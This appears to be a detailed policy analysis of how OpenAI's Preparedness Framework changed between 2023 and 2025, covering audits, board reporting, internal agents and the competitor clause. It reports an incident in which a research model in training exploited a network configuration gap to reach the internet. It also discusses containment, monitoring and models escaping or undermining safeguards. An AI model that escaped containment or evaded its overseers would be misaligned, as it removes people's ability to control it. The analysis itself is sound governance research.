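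OpenAI could also argue that it had specified its safeguards on 7 August, when it listed the new security controls. The rule requires OpenAI only to specify safeguards, not to finish building them. OpenAI went beyond this requirement by keeping each activity on hold until that activity met the controls.

But OpenAI was still deciding what protection its largest training runs needed. On 1 September it said it had held some of them back for longer while it "established higher bars" for their safety and security. Smaller-scale work continued meanwhile. If a Critical standard had to cover all further development, OpenAI had not finished specifying it by 7 August.

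The best practical defence of a partial pause is that some development makes a model safer. OpenAI couldn't improve Astra's alignment or test its safeguards without running the model. It said it prioritised safety and alignment work when moving workloads into the more secure environment. The Critical rule has no exception for such work, although the 2023 framework had one. OpenAI also didn't say that it allowed only safety work, so outsiders can't tell how much of the work made Astra more capable.

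Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by" the framework. "Slow" accurately describes what OpenAI did, but the framework uses the word "halt".

On 20 September, a research model in training used a gap in OpenAI's network settings to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. OpenAI was responding to an incident rather than a capability rating, but it showed that it could interrupt far more of its work than it had in August.

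The incident also casts doubt on the safeguards for development. In August OpenAI said its new network controls were designed to stop a single compromised workload or service from reaching the internet without authorisation. A month later a model got out through a configuration error. IT之家 does not say what caused the error or whether the model had Critical capability, so the incident doesn't prove that Astra's safeguards were inadequate.

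### Did OpenAI set a Critical standard?

OpenAI publicly described its safeguards before it restarted the largest run on 28 August, but it does not appear to have published a general standard for safeguards on Critical models. In its posts of 7 and 18 August, it listed measures such as isolation, monitoring and encryption, but did not specify how well they must work or which of them every Critical model must have.

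OpenAI came closest to setting a standard in its announcement of 1 September, four days after the run restarted. It wrote that its safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra for the hacking described in the Critical threshold, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. These aims are clear, but outsiders would need a definition of "robustly" to check whether Astra met them. For example, OpenAI reported a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent without saying what rate it would have considered too low.

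The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the standard, so OpenAI may have specified one internally. If so, staff could have applied it before allowing each piece of work to resume, and OpenAI would have a good case that it followed the rule. The posts don't show whether OpenAI wrote such a standard, when it was completed, or what the Safety Advisory Group advised about a halt.

### What happened to the new framework?

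OpenAI did not update the framework before Astra reached Critical, though it had almost 16 months between publishing the 2025 framework and announcing its doubts about Astra. It had said only that it "expected" to make the update, so it did not break a promise, but its prediction was wrong. As a result, OpenAI worked out what Critical models needed while it was preparing to release one, when a delay would be most damaging.

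On 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework. Constantin called this a rewrite and reported that OpenAI believed the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI wanted a broader approach that would cover training as well as release. The Hugging Face break-in had shown the need for this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do.

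The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which was responsible for this work, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The 2025 framework was still in use on 1 September. OpenAI quoted its definition of Critical almost word for word and, in the announcement, linked the framework's name to the April 2025 post about the revision.

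On 28 September OpenAI described part of what might replace the Preparedness Framework. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, each document would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and said it was working on "a framework to codify these practices". It didn't say whether this would be the next Preparedness Framework or a separate document.

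Astra had shown that the 2025 framework's focus on tests before release was a weakness. A safety case would address this by requiring OpenAI to justify each training run, so it would have to examine the danger before the model gained new abilities. On 18 November, OpenAI published a post describing its safeguards from training to release. According to IT之家's summary of the post, OpenAI was introducing a safety case process. OpenAI had still not published a new framework by early December.

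On 30 November OpenAI also proposed industry-wide thresholds for AI that surpasses human abilities, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI said its September pause had set it back against its rivals, and cited this as a reason for common rules. The risk of losing ground may also help explain why OpenAI chose a partial pause for Astra.

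## Which obligations became stricter and which looser?

OpenAI loosened more of its procedures than it tightened. In 2025 it weakened or dropped its promises about outside audits, safety drills and reports to the board. But it also extended the framework to AI agents that only its own staff use, and added to the text a promise to publish its test results.

A provision is stricter if it applies in more cases, requires more of OpenAI or leaves the company less discretion, and looser if it does the opposite. "Mixed" means one part became stricter and another looser, and "unclear" means the wording doesn't show which. These labels describe what OpenAI promised, which sometimes differs from what it did.

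| Provision | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Mitigations must bring the risk down to Medium | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Mixed |
| Developing a dangerous model | Mitigations must bring a Critical model down to High, but safety work may continue | At Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards | Mixed |
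| Security at High | Harden security, with a few examples of how | Follow a list of required practices | Stricter |
| Misaligned models | At Critical, have dependable evidence of alignment | From High in cybersecurity, have safeguards of OpenAI's choice | Mixed |
| Agents used only inside OpenAI | The release rule covers only external use | The framework covers significant internal agents | Stricter |
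| Changes to an existing release | No specific rule | Reassess after a significant change, such as publishing the weights | Stricter |
| Derived models | No specific rule | Ordinarily no extra safety measures if the original was below High | Unclear |
| Frequency of testing | Before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before release, and during development if forecasts justify it | Looser |
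| Outside audits | Independent auditors will check test results and mitigations | Outsiders test models and safeguards if OpenAI thinks it warranted | Looser |
| Safety drills | A recommended minimum of one a year | No requirement | Looser |
| Regular reports | A monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), leadership and the board | No requirement | Looser |
| Documents for the board | The board receives them without asking | The board can require them | Looser |
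| Appointing the SAG | Leadership consults the board | Leadership appoints the members | Looser |
| Unknown risks | A continual search for new categories | A periodic review of the categories | Looser |
| Forecasting | A duty to forecast risks | Some duties if a forecast exists, but no general duty to make one | Looser |
| Public disclosure | No promise to publish | Publish test results and reasons for major deployments | Stricter |
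| Staff access to results | Reports and decisions visible within the company, with redactions | A summary on request, with some limits | Looser |
| Violations | No procedure | Any employee can report one, and OpenAI must investigate appropriately | Stricter |
| Reviewing the framework | Whenever a team sees a need | At least once a year | Stricter |
| Competitors' releases | No allowance | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards under certain conditions | Looser |

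The rules for releasing and developing a dangerous model became stricter in some ways and looser in others. OpenAI now needs better evidence about its safeguards to release such a model, but it no longer describes how much risk may remain. It also removed the safety-work exception to the halt on development, though a forecast no longer clearly triggers that halt.

Derived models are harder to judge. OpenAI can fine-tune a model, distil it by training a smaller model to imitate it, or quantise it by storing its weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run. In a footnote, OpenAI says such models will "ordinarily" need no additional safety measures if the original was below High, unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly. That is sensible for quantisation, which adds no new training. It is riskier for fine-tuning, since further training can add new abilities,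 as it did with deep research. The footnote also doesn't make clear whether "safety measures" include tests.

OpenAI's change log mentions only two of the ten looser provisions, the end of the yearly drills and the clause on competitors. thezvi warns readers not to rely on the log because it is incomplete. The log also omits most of the stricter provisions, including the yearly review and the procedure for violations.

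### Outside audits

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that independent third parties "will" audit its Scorecard evaluations and the corresponding mitigations, either by reproducing the results or by checking that the methods were sound. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would decide how often to hold audits, and leadership or the board could also request one.

The 2025 framework instead has three weaker provisions for outside review. If OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing, it will have outsiders evaluate the model "when available and feasible". It will also have outsiders try to defeat the model's safeguards, on similar terms. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) may also ask independent experts for their opinion of the evidence.

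An outside tester usually brings its own questions and reports how the model did, whereas an auditor checks whether OpenAI's own figures are right. For example, an auditor who reproduced OpenAI's test of laboratory protocols might have noticed before the release that o3's score was too high, but a tester with different questions would have had no reason to check it.

The old promise of audits also had gaps. The SAG could have scheduled them very rarely, and OpenAI acknowledged that it might not find suitable auditors. The Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework* had already called for a stronger commitment to outside evaluation, and perhaps for outside oversight of how OpenAI implemented the framework.

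The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI ignored the audit promise and calls the new text "weaker but more honest". An accurate description is better for readers than a promise the company doesn't keep, but OpenAI could also have made the text honest by commissioning the audits.

thezvi expects OpenAI to use its discretion badly. It could decide against an outside evaluation, he says, or give the testers very little time and then shrug off what they find. The first of these worries is about the text, and he is right that nothing in it would prevent this. In practice OpenAI has continued to use outsiders. METR's 2025 review of how the company tested gpt-oss-120b came close to an audit of methods, and four evaluators signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026. But under the framework, OpenAI could do without this kind of work for its next model.

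OpenAI kept a firm commitment to audits in one area, security. For models with High capability, it requires third-party auditors to check its security controls regularly, and says it will publish summaries of the main findings. OpenAI may have kept this commitment because security auditors already have established standards, several of which it names, while no comparable standard exists for checking whether a test of biological weapons capability was sound.

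The security list as a whole is stricter than the 2023 text, which gave only three examples of what hardening "might require". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still criticizes the list because most of it consists of general principles, such as giving people no more access than they need. It suggests that OpenAI instead state which attackers it expects to withstand, publish the results of test break-ins and disclose its record of security incidents. An outsider could use that information to judge how hard a model would be to steal, which the list doesn't show.

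### What the board receives

Under the 2023 framework, the board of directors automatically received the SAG's cases and other documents. The Preparedness team also sent the board a monthly report on test results, misuse, forecasts and possible new risks.

OpenAI removed these promises in 2025. It still says that the board's Safety and Security Committee will have "visibility into processes" and can require reports, and the board can still reverse a decision. But directors are unlikely to ask for a document if they don't know there is a problem. If the SAG recommended delaying a model and the chief executive rejected the advice, the board might now find out only by asking, or after the release. Under the 2023 text, it would have received the SAG's case when the chief executive did.

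The loss may be smaller than it looks. The SAG's chair, leadership or the board could always change how often the monthly report appeared. OpenAI also now has a specialised committee, announced in May 2024, which oversees major model releases, according to the company's February update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). A few directors with that job may follow the subject more closely than a full board would. OpenAI may also still send them everything it used to send, although the framework no longer requires it to.

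The board lost some influence over the SAG as well. Leadership used to consult the board before appointing the group's members and chair, but the 2025 text omits this step. OpenAI described the consultation in 2023 as common for important roles, so it may continue informally. But because the SAG advises the chief executive, it matters whether anyone else has a say in its membership.

The process for amending the framework also changed. Under the 2023 version, a team proposing an amendment had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. Now the SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, but the text doesn't require a summary of the opposing evidence. The 2025 framework also assigns no duties to the Preparedness team by name, so disbanding that team would not break the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026,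 which OpenAI denied.

### Agents inside the company

The clearest improvement is in how OpenAI treats its own use of AI. In 2023 it defined deployment as releasing a technology "for external impact". It tested models during training and limited further development of those rated Critical, but its deployment rule didn't cover internal use. Its engineers could therefore use a model rated High that didn't meet the standard for release.

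The 2025 framework covers internal agents if they are significant and substantially extend what AI systems can do. It also adds the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use of models rated High in cybersecurity. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved no customer, showed why rules on internal use matter.

These rules replaced a single sentence from 2023, which required dependable evidence that a Critical model would not start Critical-level tasks without being asked. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes that sentence as frustrating because a model that literally met the condition would be nearly safe, but OpenAI didn't say how to get the evidence or how strong it had to be.

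The revised text on misalignment is more detailed and applies earlier, at the High capability threshold. But OpenAI no longer has to show that the model is aligned, since it can rely on monitoring or restricted access instead. There is a good case for allowing this at High, because safeguards that work even on an untrustworthy model are useful when nobody can be sure which models to trust.

If OpenAI does rely on a model's good behaviour, the evidence for that behaviour may be weak. According to the same commentary, a model could act harmfully so rarely that it never does so in a test. If a model did something catastrophic once in a million tasks, the chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests would be about 1 per cent. In ten million tasks for real users, it would happen about ten times.

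The case for relying on containment is weaker at the Critical level, because a model that can break into many well-defended systems might also escape its own containment. Separate evidence of alignment is therefore most valuable at this level. OpenAI says its approach to Critical models must be robust to misalignment, but the 2025 text doesn't repeat the earlier requirement for dependable evidence of alignment. OpenAI was stricter than its policy when it required alignment tests before its staff could use Astra as a coding agent.

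### Preparing for dangers that have not appeared yet

Some safeguards take months to build, so OpenAI promised in 2023 to forecast how its models' dangerous abilities would develop. It planned to use the forecasts for an internal "preparedness roadmap".

In its 2025 revision, OpenAI dropped the general duty to make forecasts. Some of the 2025 rules still depend on forecasts, because they apply when OpenAI expects a model to cross a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* considers the 2023 version better on this point.

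OpenAI still made useful forecasts, including early warnings about biology and cybersecurity. It was less prepared when Astra reached Critical. A monthly forecast might have given it more time, although OpenAI could also have failed to act on it.

The two commentators disagree about OpenAI's removal of the "unknown unknowns" category. thezvi thinks OpenAI was right to include it in 2023, because it treated unidentified dangers as a threat in their own right. He objects that OpenAI will now revise the framework only once such a danger is known. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the removal, saying the category "never made sense" and that OpenAI ignored it.

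Rating unknown risks Low or Medium was little more than a guess, because nobody can test a model for a danger they haven't thought of. But looking for new dangers still makes sense, and OpenAI could have deleted the Scorecard's row for unknown risks and kept the search. The Research Categories only partly replace that search, because they contain dangers that OpenAI has already identified.

OpenAI added a promise to review the framework at least once a year. It had published no new version by the first anniversary, 15 April 2026, but the promise doesn't require it to revise the framework or announce a review, so outsiders can't tell whether it complied.

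The 2023 framework included safety drills, in which staff would practise for fast-moving emergencies. OpenAI intended the drills to build "muscle memory" and prepare staff for pressure from the company's business or culture. In 2025 it said it would "deprioritize" drills in favour of continuously attacking and assessing its safeguards, which it called a more durable approach.

Constant testing of safeguards is probably worth more than one drill a year, but it shows only whether somebody can get past a safeguard, not what OpenAI's staff do after somebody has. A drill could help establish, for example, whether an engineer would really stop an expensive training run in the middle of the night, as OpenAI's rules for serious alerts about Astra could require. OpenAI may still hold drills, since giving them a lower priority doesn't mean ending them, but no rule now sets a minimum.

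### More for the public, less for staff

In the 2023 framework, OpenAI said that reports and decisions would be visible to the board and within the company. It did not promise to make them public, although it did publish ratings in its system cards. The 2025 framework adds that promise for "major deployments".

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* suggests that OpenAI was probably just planning to keep sharing what it already shared. Even so, OpenAI would now break its own policy if it stopped. The commentary also points out that the promise covers only the Tracked Categories, so OpenAI doesn't have to publish its findings about long-range autonomy, which may determine whether a model needs safeguards against misalignment.

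OpenAI doesn't define a major deployment, but its announcement promised to publish findings with "each frontier model release". The meaning of "frontier" can determine whether OpenAI publishes safety findings, as with GPT-4.1, which it had just released without a system card. Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI governance lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of the term as an excuse not to publish safety evaluations of powerful models. The promise would be much stronger if OpenAI had said which releases it covered.

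OpenAI's employees lost some access to reports and decisions. Under the 2023 version, they could expect to see these in full, except for redactions where a project was secret. Now they can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation. The restriction is reasonable as a security control, since detailed results about biological weapons or hacking could help an attacker. But a summary can leave out an uncertain result that would have worried a specialist.

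One of the stricter provisions lets any employee report a possible violation of the framework. OpenAI promises to investigate appropriately and correct any violation it confirms. The 2023 framework had no such procedure. However, the provision is weakened because an employee who has seen only a summary is less likely to notice a violation. OpenAI also investigates these reports itself and doesn't promise to tell the public or the board what it finds.

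### If a competitor releases a dangerous model

The most controversial new provision lets OpenAI change its safeguards in response to another company. It applies if another frontier developer produces a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that kind of capability, on these conditions:

- it has rigorously confirmed what the other developer did;
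- it judges that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI bases the clause on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists. Suppose OpenAI normally requires its biological safeguards to hold off a skilled team for 500 hours, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards last only 50. Terrorists would probably use the rival's model. Lowering OpenAI's standard to 200 hours might then add very little danger, and biologists could get help with more of their legitimate work.

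Critics said the clause would encourage a race to the bottom, in which each company weakens its safeguards because the others have. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus agreed, and took the clause to mean that nothing OpenAI said about safety was "carved in stone". *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* argues that the clause supports the hypothesis that AI developers will race to the bottom without regulation.

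OpenAI replies in the clause itself that it will stay more protective than the other developer "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". In the change log, it also presents the clause as a way to reinforce responsible practices across the industry.

The last condition limits the race. In the example, OpenAI could not go down to 50 hours. If the rival had an identical clause, it could not respond by weakening its own safeguards further, because OpenAI's would still be stronger. Two companies that followed the rule honestly would therefore not keep weakening their safeguards in response to each other. But every other developer could still lower its safeguards towards those of the least careful one.

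This depends on the companies agreeing about whose safeguards are stronger. If one has better refusals and the other has better checks on its customers, each could sincerely claim to be more protective and use the other as a reason to relax. To prevent this, thezvi wants a stricter condition. OpenAI's model would have to be no more capable than the rival's, and its protections would have to include everything the rival does and more, as judged by a trusted third party or in some similar way.

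His condition about capability would close another gap. Two models can both be rated High when one is just over the threshold and the other is close to Critical. If the rival's model were the weaker one, OpenAI could have slightly better safeguards and still release something much more dangerous. The condition about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. thezvi worries that the clause will be an easy excuse, especially when the competitor is well behind.

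He still sees some benefit in the clause. A company that acts recklessly gains less of an advantage if its competitors can follow, and OpenAI would have to draw attention to what that company had done. He would also require OpenAI to name the company and explain how its behaviour had increased the risk.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also supports the clause, although it expresses doubt that OpenAI will stay more protective than its rivals. It argues that a promise to admit the change and share evidence is better than the alternative, and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. This defence is reasonable, because under the 2023 framework OpenAI could have responded to commercial pressure by amending its rules to weaken them, with no duty to explain the change publicly.

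The framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements when a rival "might develop or release" a dangerous system, while OpenAI's announcement mentions only a release. A model that the rival keeps to itself does little to help terrorists, so its development is a poor reason for OpenAI to weaken its protections against misuse.

The second, more serious problem is that the SAG already considers the risk from other companies' models when it judges whether any High model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI could therefore use an ordinary review to accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor, without invoking the clause or having to acknowledge anything publicly.

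Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause does cover Critical models, but OpenAI can also release one without a rival doing so first if it judges the safeguards sufficient, as it did with Astra.

OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause by early December 2026, though this is hard to confirm because the acknowledgement could be a single line in a system card. OpenAI justified releasing Astra by arguing that the safeguards were good enough, not that a rival had lowered the standard. In November, it complained that its September pause had set it back against competitors and asked for industry-wide rules.

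### What the count shows

Of the 20 provisions in the table, ten became looser, six became stricter, three are mixed and one is unclear. The looser ones mostly concern either checks on OpenAI's decisions or regular work that it used to promise whether or not a release was coming. The stricter ones mostly extend what the framework covers or set out procedures that the 2023 version lacked.

The totals depend heavily on how the table divides the text. Counting the monthly reports, the documents for the board and the consultation about the SAG as one provision about the board would reduce the looser total from 10 to 8. OpenAI groups its required security practices under six headings. Giving each heading its own row would raise the stricter total from 6 to 11, and OpenAI would appear to have tightened more obligations than it loosened.

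A count also gives every provision the same weight. The yearly review, which OpenAI could satisfy with a private meeting, counts as one stricter provision, and so does the coverage of internal agents, which affects some of its most powerful systems. Comparing the wording can also mislead. If OpenAI never carried out the audits it promised in 2023, deleting the promise made the text much looser but changed little in practice.

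The count also doesn't measure how firmly each provision binds the company. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* classifies provisions by their force and concludes that the framework "requests" some safety measures but "demands" none. One of its reasons is that leadership can make decisions without the SAG. The 2023 framework gave leadership the same power, so its stricter promises might not be rated much more binding by that criterion.

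The loss of audits and automatic reports to the board is the most important change in the table if the main concern is that OpenAI's leaders will overrule their safety staff. But the new coverage of internal systems could outweigh several of the losses for someone more worried about an agent doing damage from inside the company.

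## Did observers think the revision tightened or loosened the framework?

Some experts welcomed the revision, while others accused OpenAI of abandoning its promises. Of two commentators who compared the versions closely, one called the revision a step backwards overall, and the other thought it was better organised but still not much of a commitment.

Two systematic studies later found that the framework leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion, though one ranked it second among twelve companies' frameworks. Both studied only the 2025 text, so neither directly measured whether the revision tightened or loosened the framework.

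### The first reactions

The day after OpenAI published the revision, Goldman and Kahn reported that it had split experts on AI safety and security. Several had praised the company on social media for releasing it voluntarily. They also liked the clearer risk categories and what they saw as a stronger emphasis on new dangers, such as models that copy themselves or evade safeguards.

The revision's treatment of self-copying is an odd thing to praise, because OpenAI had just moved self-copying from the Critical threshold to a Research Category. The move made the danger more visible in the text, but OpenAI no longer had to treat a model as Critical because it could copy itself.

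Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who criticised the company for dropping tests of fine-tuned models, also gave it credit for the update, which he said was probably a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required".

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology also thought it useful for companies to share their thinking, but she worried that OpenAI might be moving the goalposts. She said it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their models were getting close to it. Her concern fits persuasion, which OpenAI dropped after rating several models Medium, but not biology, which OpenAI kept tracking while warning that its models were close to High.

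Most of the other critics in the article objected to the removal of persuasion from the framework. This was Courtney Radsch's specific complaint, though she also called the framework another example of the technology sector's "hubris". Oren Etzioni called the removal a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at the research institute RAND Europe, was more neutral. He thought OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for regulators or for its own rules on using its products, and said it remained to be seen how well that would work in politics.

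Gary Marcus went further and accused OpenAI of eroding its promises "little by little". Max Tegmark's statement was mainly about the whole industry, which he said was racing to build AI that nobody could control.

These quick reactions show which changes looked worst at first, but they are weak evidence about the revision as a whole. None of the experts named in the article discussed the Safeguards Reports or the new rules for agents inside OpenAI, which are among the revision's most important additions.

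### Better reasoning, but thin commitments

Zach Stein-Perlman, who also grades AI companies on his website AI Lab Watch, commented on both of those additions. He thought OpenAI now had a clearer idea of how tests and safeguards fit together. He also considered its treatment of misaligned models inside the company much better than the single sentence on alignment in the 2023 version.

His main complaint was that OpenAI didn't say how good its safeguards had to be. He pointed out that the requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk applies equally to a model that gives a novice slightly too much help and to one that could design a pandemic, so OpenAI's staff can't tell from it what High in particular requires.

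Stein-Perlman found a similar gap in the biological threshold. A model counts as High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, but OpenAI doesn't say how many novices it must be able to help. He asked whether it was 0.01 per cent of them or all of them. Without a number, evaluators could agree on a model's test results and still disagree about whether it was High.

He also wanted OpenAI to add a safety margin to its test results, to allow for better elicitation later. He believed OpenAI had rushed tests in the past to avoid delaying a model. If earlier results were below a threshold by a large enough margin, he thought, it could release a slightly stronger model and finish the remaining tests afterwards. This would loosen one rule, but the extra time might make the results more reliable.

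Stein-Perlman worried less about misuse than about misalignment, because OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers and he expected people to notice small-scale misuse before anyone managed something much worse. His greater concern about misalignment helps explain why the rules on internal use mattered so much to his verdict. He also accepted the removal of persuasion from the framework, because he was less worried about models changing people's views.

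### A step backwards?

thezvi said there was "a lot to like" in the revision. He praised OpenAI for spelling out its safeguards for High models and for promising to start work on safeguards before they were needed. He also liked its recognition that a test result holds only under certain conditions. A model might be safe to offer through OpenAI's servers, for example, but dangerous if customers could train it further. Even so, he thought the revision was "on net like a step backwards".

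One of his two basic objections is that OpenAI prepares only for dangers it can name and measure. This can work while people can anticipate what a model might do, but a model much more intelligent than its developers could find a route to harm nobody had listed. He therefore thinks the framework suits modest improvements on today's models but doesn't seriously address superintelligence.

He also thinks the framework considers too few causes of harm. OpenAI considers malicious users and misaligned models. He notes that Google's approach to safety also includes honest mistakes and dangers that arise when several AI systems interact.

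thezvi's other basic objection is to OpenAI's reliance on layers of ordinary safeguards. If three safeguards each stop 90 per cent of attacks and fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 will get past all three. But if attacks that defeat the first also tend to defeat the others, the figure could be close to one in ten. He expects such defences to slow attackers down, but not to hold if people have long access to a model well above the High threshold.

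He was most alarmed by OpenAI's plan to require stronger safeguards when a dangerous model undermines the ones it has. He argues that such a model is both misaligned and dangerous, so OpenAI shouldn't even consider releasing it. He accepts defences against an untrustworthy model as an extra layer, but calls it "madness" to make them the main plan.

He calls the change to the release rule "a rather large retreat" from OpenAI's commitments, but also says it makes no functional difference. In both versions, OpenAI could release a model with dangerous abilities once it had dealt with the risk. OpenAI didn't explain how in 2023, so readers could hope that it would find ordinary safeguards inadequate and remove the dangerous abilities instead. By 2025 it had described its safeguards and made clear that it expected them to work, so there was less reason to hope it would choose the stricter option.

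thezvi also saw no precaution in the framework that went against OpenAI's business interests. Protecting a model from thieves, for example, also protects it from competitors. Later events count partly against him, since OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August 2026, which was presumably costly. But OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face break-in, so the pause doesn't show that the framework alone would have made it accept that cost.

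### Who should be able to stop a release?

thezvi wanted four separate groups to have a veto over training and release: the Preparedness team, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), OpenAI's leadership and the board. Neither version gave the first two a veto.

Giving more groups a veto would block more dangerous models, but also more safe ones. Suppose four groups each had a veto, judged independently, and objected to 70 per cent of dangerous models and 5 per cent of safe ones. Fewer than 1 per cent of dangerous models would get past all four, but the company would also hold back about 19 per cent of its safe models.

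In practice the four groups would not be independent. Leadership appoints the SAG's members, and all four might rely on the same test results. They would tend to make the same mistakes, so the extra vetoes would add less protection than the example suggests.

### Does the framework demand anything?

Sam Coggins and five colleagues studied the powers of these groups more systematically in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They used affordance theory, which began in psychology and describes what an object makes possible for a particular person. A speed bump, for example, discourages fast driving, while a locked gate stops a car altogether. Other researchers had already applied the theory to policies.

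The researchers sorted passages of the framework using six labels. "Request" and "demand" apply to passages that call for an action. "Encourage", "discourage", "refuse" and "allow" apply to passages about something a person already wants to do. "Demand" and "refuse" are the strongest because people can't work around a demand or a refusal.

| Label | An example from the researchers' analysis |
| --- | --- |
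| Demand | None |
| Refuse | The SAG may not block a decision by leadership |
| Request | The board's safety committee should oversee leadership's decisions |
| Encourage | Leadership may release models that would once have been rated Medium |
| Discourage | The SAG has less reason to recommend extra safeguards for those models |
| Allow | Leadership may reject the SAG's safety recommendations |

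Another factor in the method is whether people are in a position to act, which requires them to know about an option, have the skill to use it and have enough authority for others to accept what they do.

To see which dangers the framework covers, the researchers compared it with MIT's catalogue, which sorts more than 1,600 AI risks into 24 categories. They found that the framework requests some evaluation in three categories and some research in another three. In the remaining 18, it merely allows OpenAI to evaluate the risk. Even the first three are only partly covered. One includes all kinds of weapons, but the framework doesn't request tests of whether a model could help develop autonomous weapons or powerful explosives.

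These numbers understate the breadth of OpenAI's testing. Many of the 18 categories, such as unfair discrimination and overreliance on AI, are outside the framework because OpenAI limited it to severe harm. The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini for several problems outside the framework, including bias and false statements, but they reply that the framework contains no specific guidelines on safeguards for the risks it leaves out.

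At least one of the labels is also doubtful. The researchers counted the framework as requesting research on competition between AI developers, based on its clause about competitors' releases. That clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards but doesn't ask anyone to do research.

They then examined what the framework lets the chief executive, the SAG and the board's safety committee do. They used one of the two strongest labels only once, for the rule that stops the SAG from blocking leadership. On their reading, the firmest rule in the document therefore protects the chief executive's freedom to decide. The chief executive or a designee is also responsible for resourcing the work.

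The researchers concluded that the framework demands nothing, partly because it is "materially nothing more" than a PDF file. By that standard, no company policy could demand anything, however strict its wording. OpenAI's 2023 promise of independent audits would also have been only a request, so this test doesn't separate firm promises from vague ones. The distinction between requesting an action and merely allowing it is more useful.

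The researchers also overstate their finding about Medium models. They say the framework encourages OpenAI to release models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm, because OpenAI wrote that the lower levels had played no operational role. But the 2023 framework already permitted those releases. A Medium rating could also reflect a fairly modest ability, such as o1's ability to write arguments about as convincing as a person's.

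The researchers recommend that OpenAI evaluate more risks, require safeguards at a lower level of capability and depend less on one person's judgement. They also want the SAG to have guaranteed time, resources and independence. They argue that organisations using OpenAI's models need their own protections, and give the example of the Australian public service, which uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product built on those models.

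The paper describes the study as a proof of concept and lists several limits. The study analysed one version of one company's framework and didn't systematically examine how the text interacts with its context, including the law, which could give a company's promises more force than the wording alone.

### Second place, with 33 per cent

Stelling and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, compared OpenAI with its competitors by scoring twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. A framework got 0 per cent on a criterion if it didn't mention the subject, 50 per cent if it covered the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 per cent if it met the highest standard. Vague promises such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm ones.

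The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total. In the study's 2026 revision, OpenAI scored 33 per cent, just behind Anthropic.

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Median company | Best score on every criterion combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identifying risks | 32% | 26% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 28% | 21% | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 38% | 41% | 21% | 54% |
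| Governance | 35% | 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 33% | 34% | 18% | 54% |

The last column describes a hypothetical company that follows the best existing practice on every criterion. Its score of 54 per cent suggests that OpenAI could improve a good deal without inventing new practices. This is especially true of governance, where companies can borrow from banking, aviation and nuclear power.

OpenAI's score of 33 per cent rates its framework, not the safety of its models, against a standard that the researchers knew AI companies didn't yet meet. The ranking is out of date in one respect, because in February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy that the researchers had scored.

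OpenAI's scores varied widely:

- **90 per cent** for explaining how it brings out a model's full abilities in tests, the highest of any company;
- **90 per cent** for having the SAG advise management, and the same for having a board committee oversee decisions about risk;
- **50 per cent** for its promise to halt development, which says nothing about withdrawing a model already in use;
- **10 per cent** for stating how secure a model must be, although it got 50 per cent for describing its security measures;
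- **0 per cent** for promising to repeat its tests at set intervals, for looking for unknown risks and for having an internal audit function.

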